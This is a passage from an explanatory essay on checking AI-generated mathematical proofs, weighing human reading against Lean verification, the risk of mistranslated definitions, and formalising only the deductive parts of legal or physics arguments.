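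Mathematicians could read each proof instead of trusting the model, but Tanswell and Berg doubt that this is practical for complex proofs. They use the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for a setup where a machine does the main work and a person watches for its mistakes. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors. Experts also rely on knowing where other people tend to go wrong, but a model can make a mistake in a routine line that no competent mathematician would get wrong. The proof's fluent style makes such errors harder to spot. Despite these difficulties, reading can still work, as it did for the unit distance proof.

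Tanswell and Berg also argue that computer verification cannot close the gap, since computers make mistakes too, such as the division errors of early Pentium processors. However, the rule-following argument does not apply to the kernel in the same way, because its programmers wrote down its rules rather than training it on examples. If a model wrote 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, Lean would reject the proof, whatever rule the model had learned. Hardware faults are still possible, but anyone who worries about them can rerun the check on another machine or with another kernel. Mathematicians have long accepted the proof of the four colour theorem, which relied on a computer to check very many cases.

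The argument is stronger when a model translates the theorem into Lean. If the model has learned a slightly wrong concept of "bounded", that concept can end up in the definition, and the kernel will then correctly verify a proof of a different theorem from the one intended. People still have to check the definitions, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

A checked proof can also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Henry Yuen, an expert on one of OpenAI's ten August results, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the Lean proof gives him no understanding, and that the written version explains the routine setup at length but hardly draws attention to its main idea. This is a good reason to want a better explanation, but not to doubt the theorem. Tanswell and Berg themselves note that many traditional proofs may not explain their results.

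### Where no formal language exists

Some fields of mathematics still lack the definitions that a formal proof would need. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* lists several that were missing from Mathlib, including those for mean-curvature flow, which describes how a surface moves as it shrinks. Such gaps can be filled. When the project to formalize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture began, Mathlib also lacked much of what the proof needed.

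Outside mathematics, the terms of an argument often cannot be fully defined. A lawyer could formalise the premises that a contract is invalid if one party signed it under duress and that a certain party did so. Lean could confirm that the contract's invalidity follows from these premises, but it could not determine whether a threat to end a business relationship amounts to duress, which depends on evidence, precedent and judgment.

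The best available method is often to formalise only the deductive part of an argument and list its assumptions. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), a physics paper, does this for its mathematical statements, and warns that much more can go wrong in physics than a conclusion failing to follow from its assumptions. Experts and experiments still have to test those assumptions. The formal part makes this easier, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one listed assumption.
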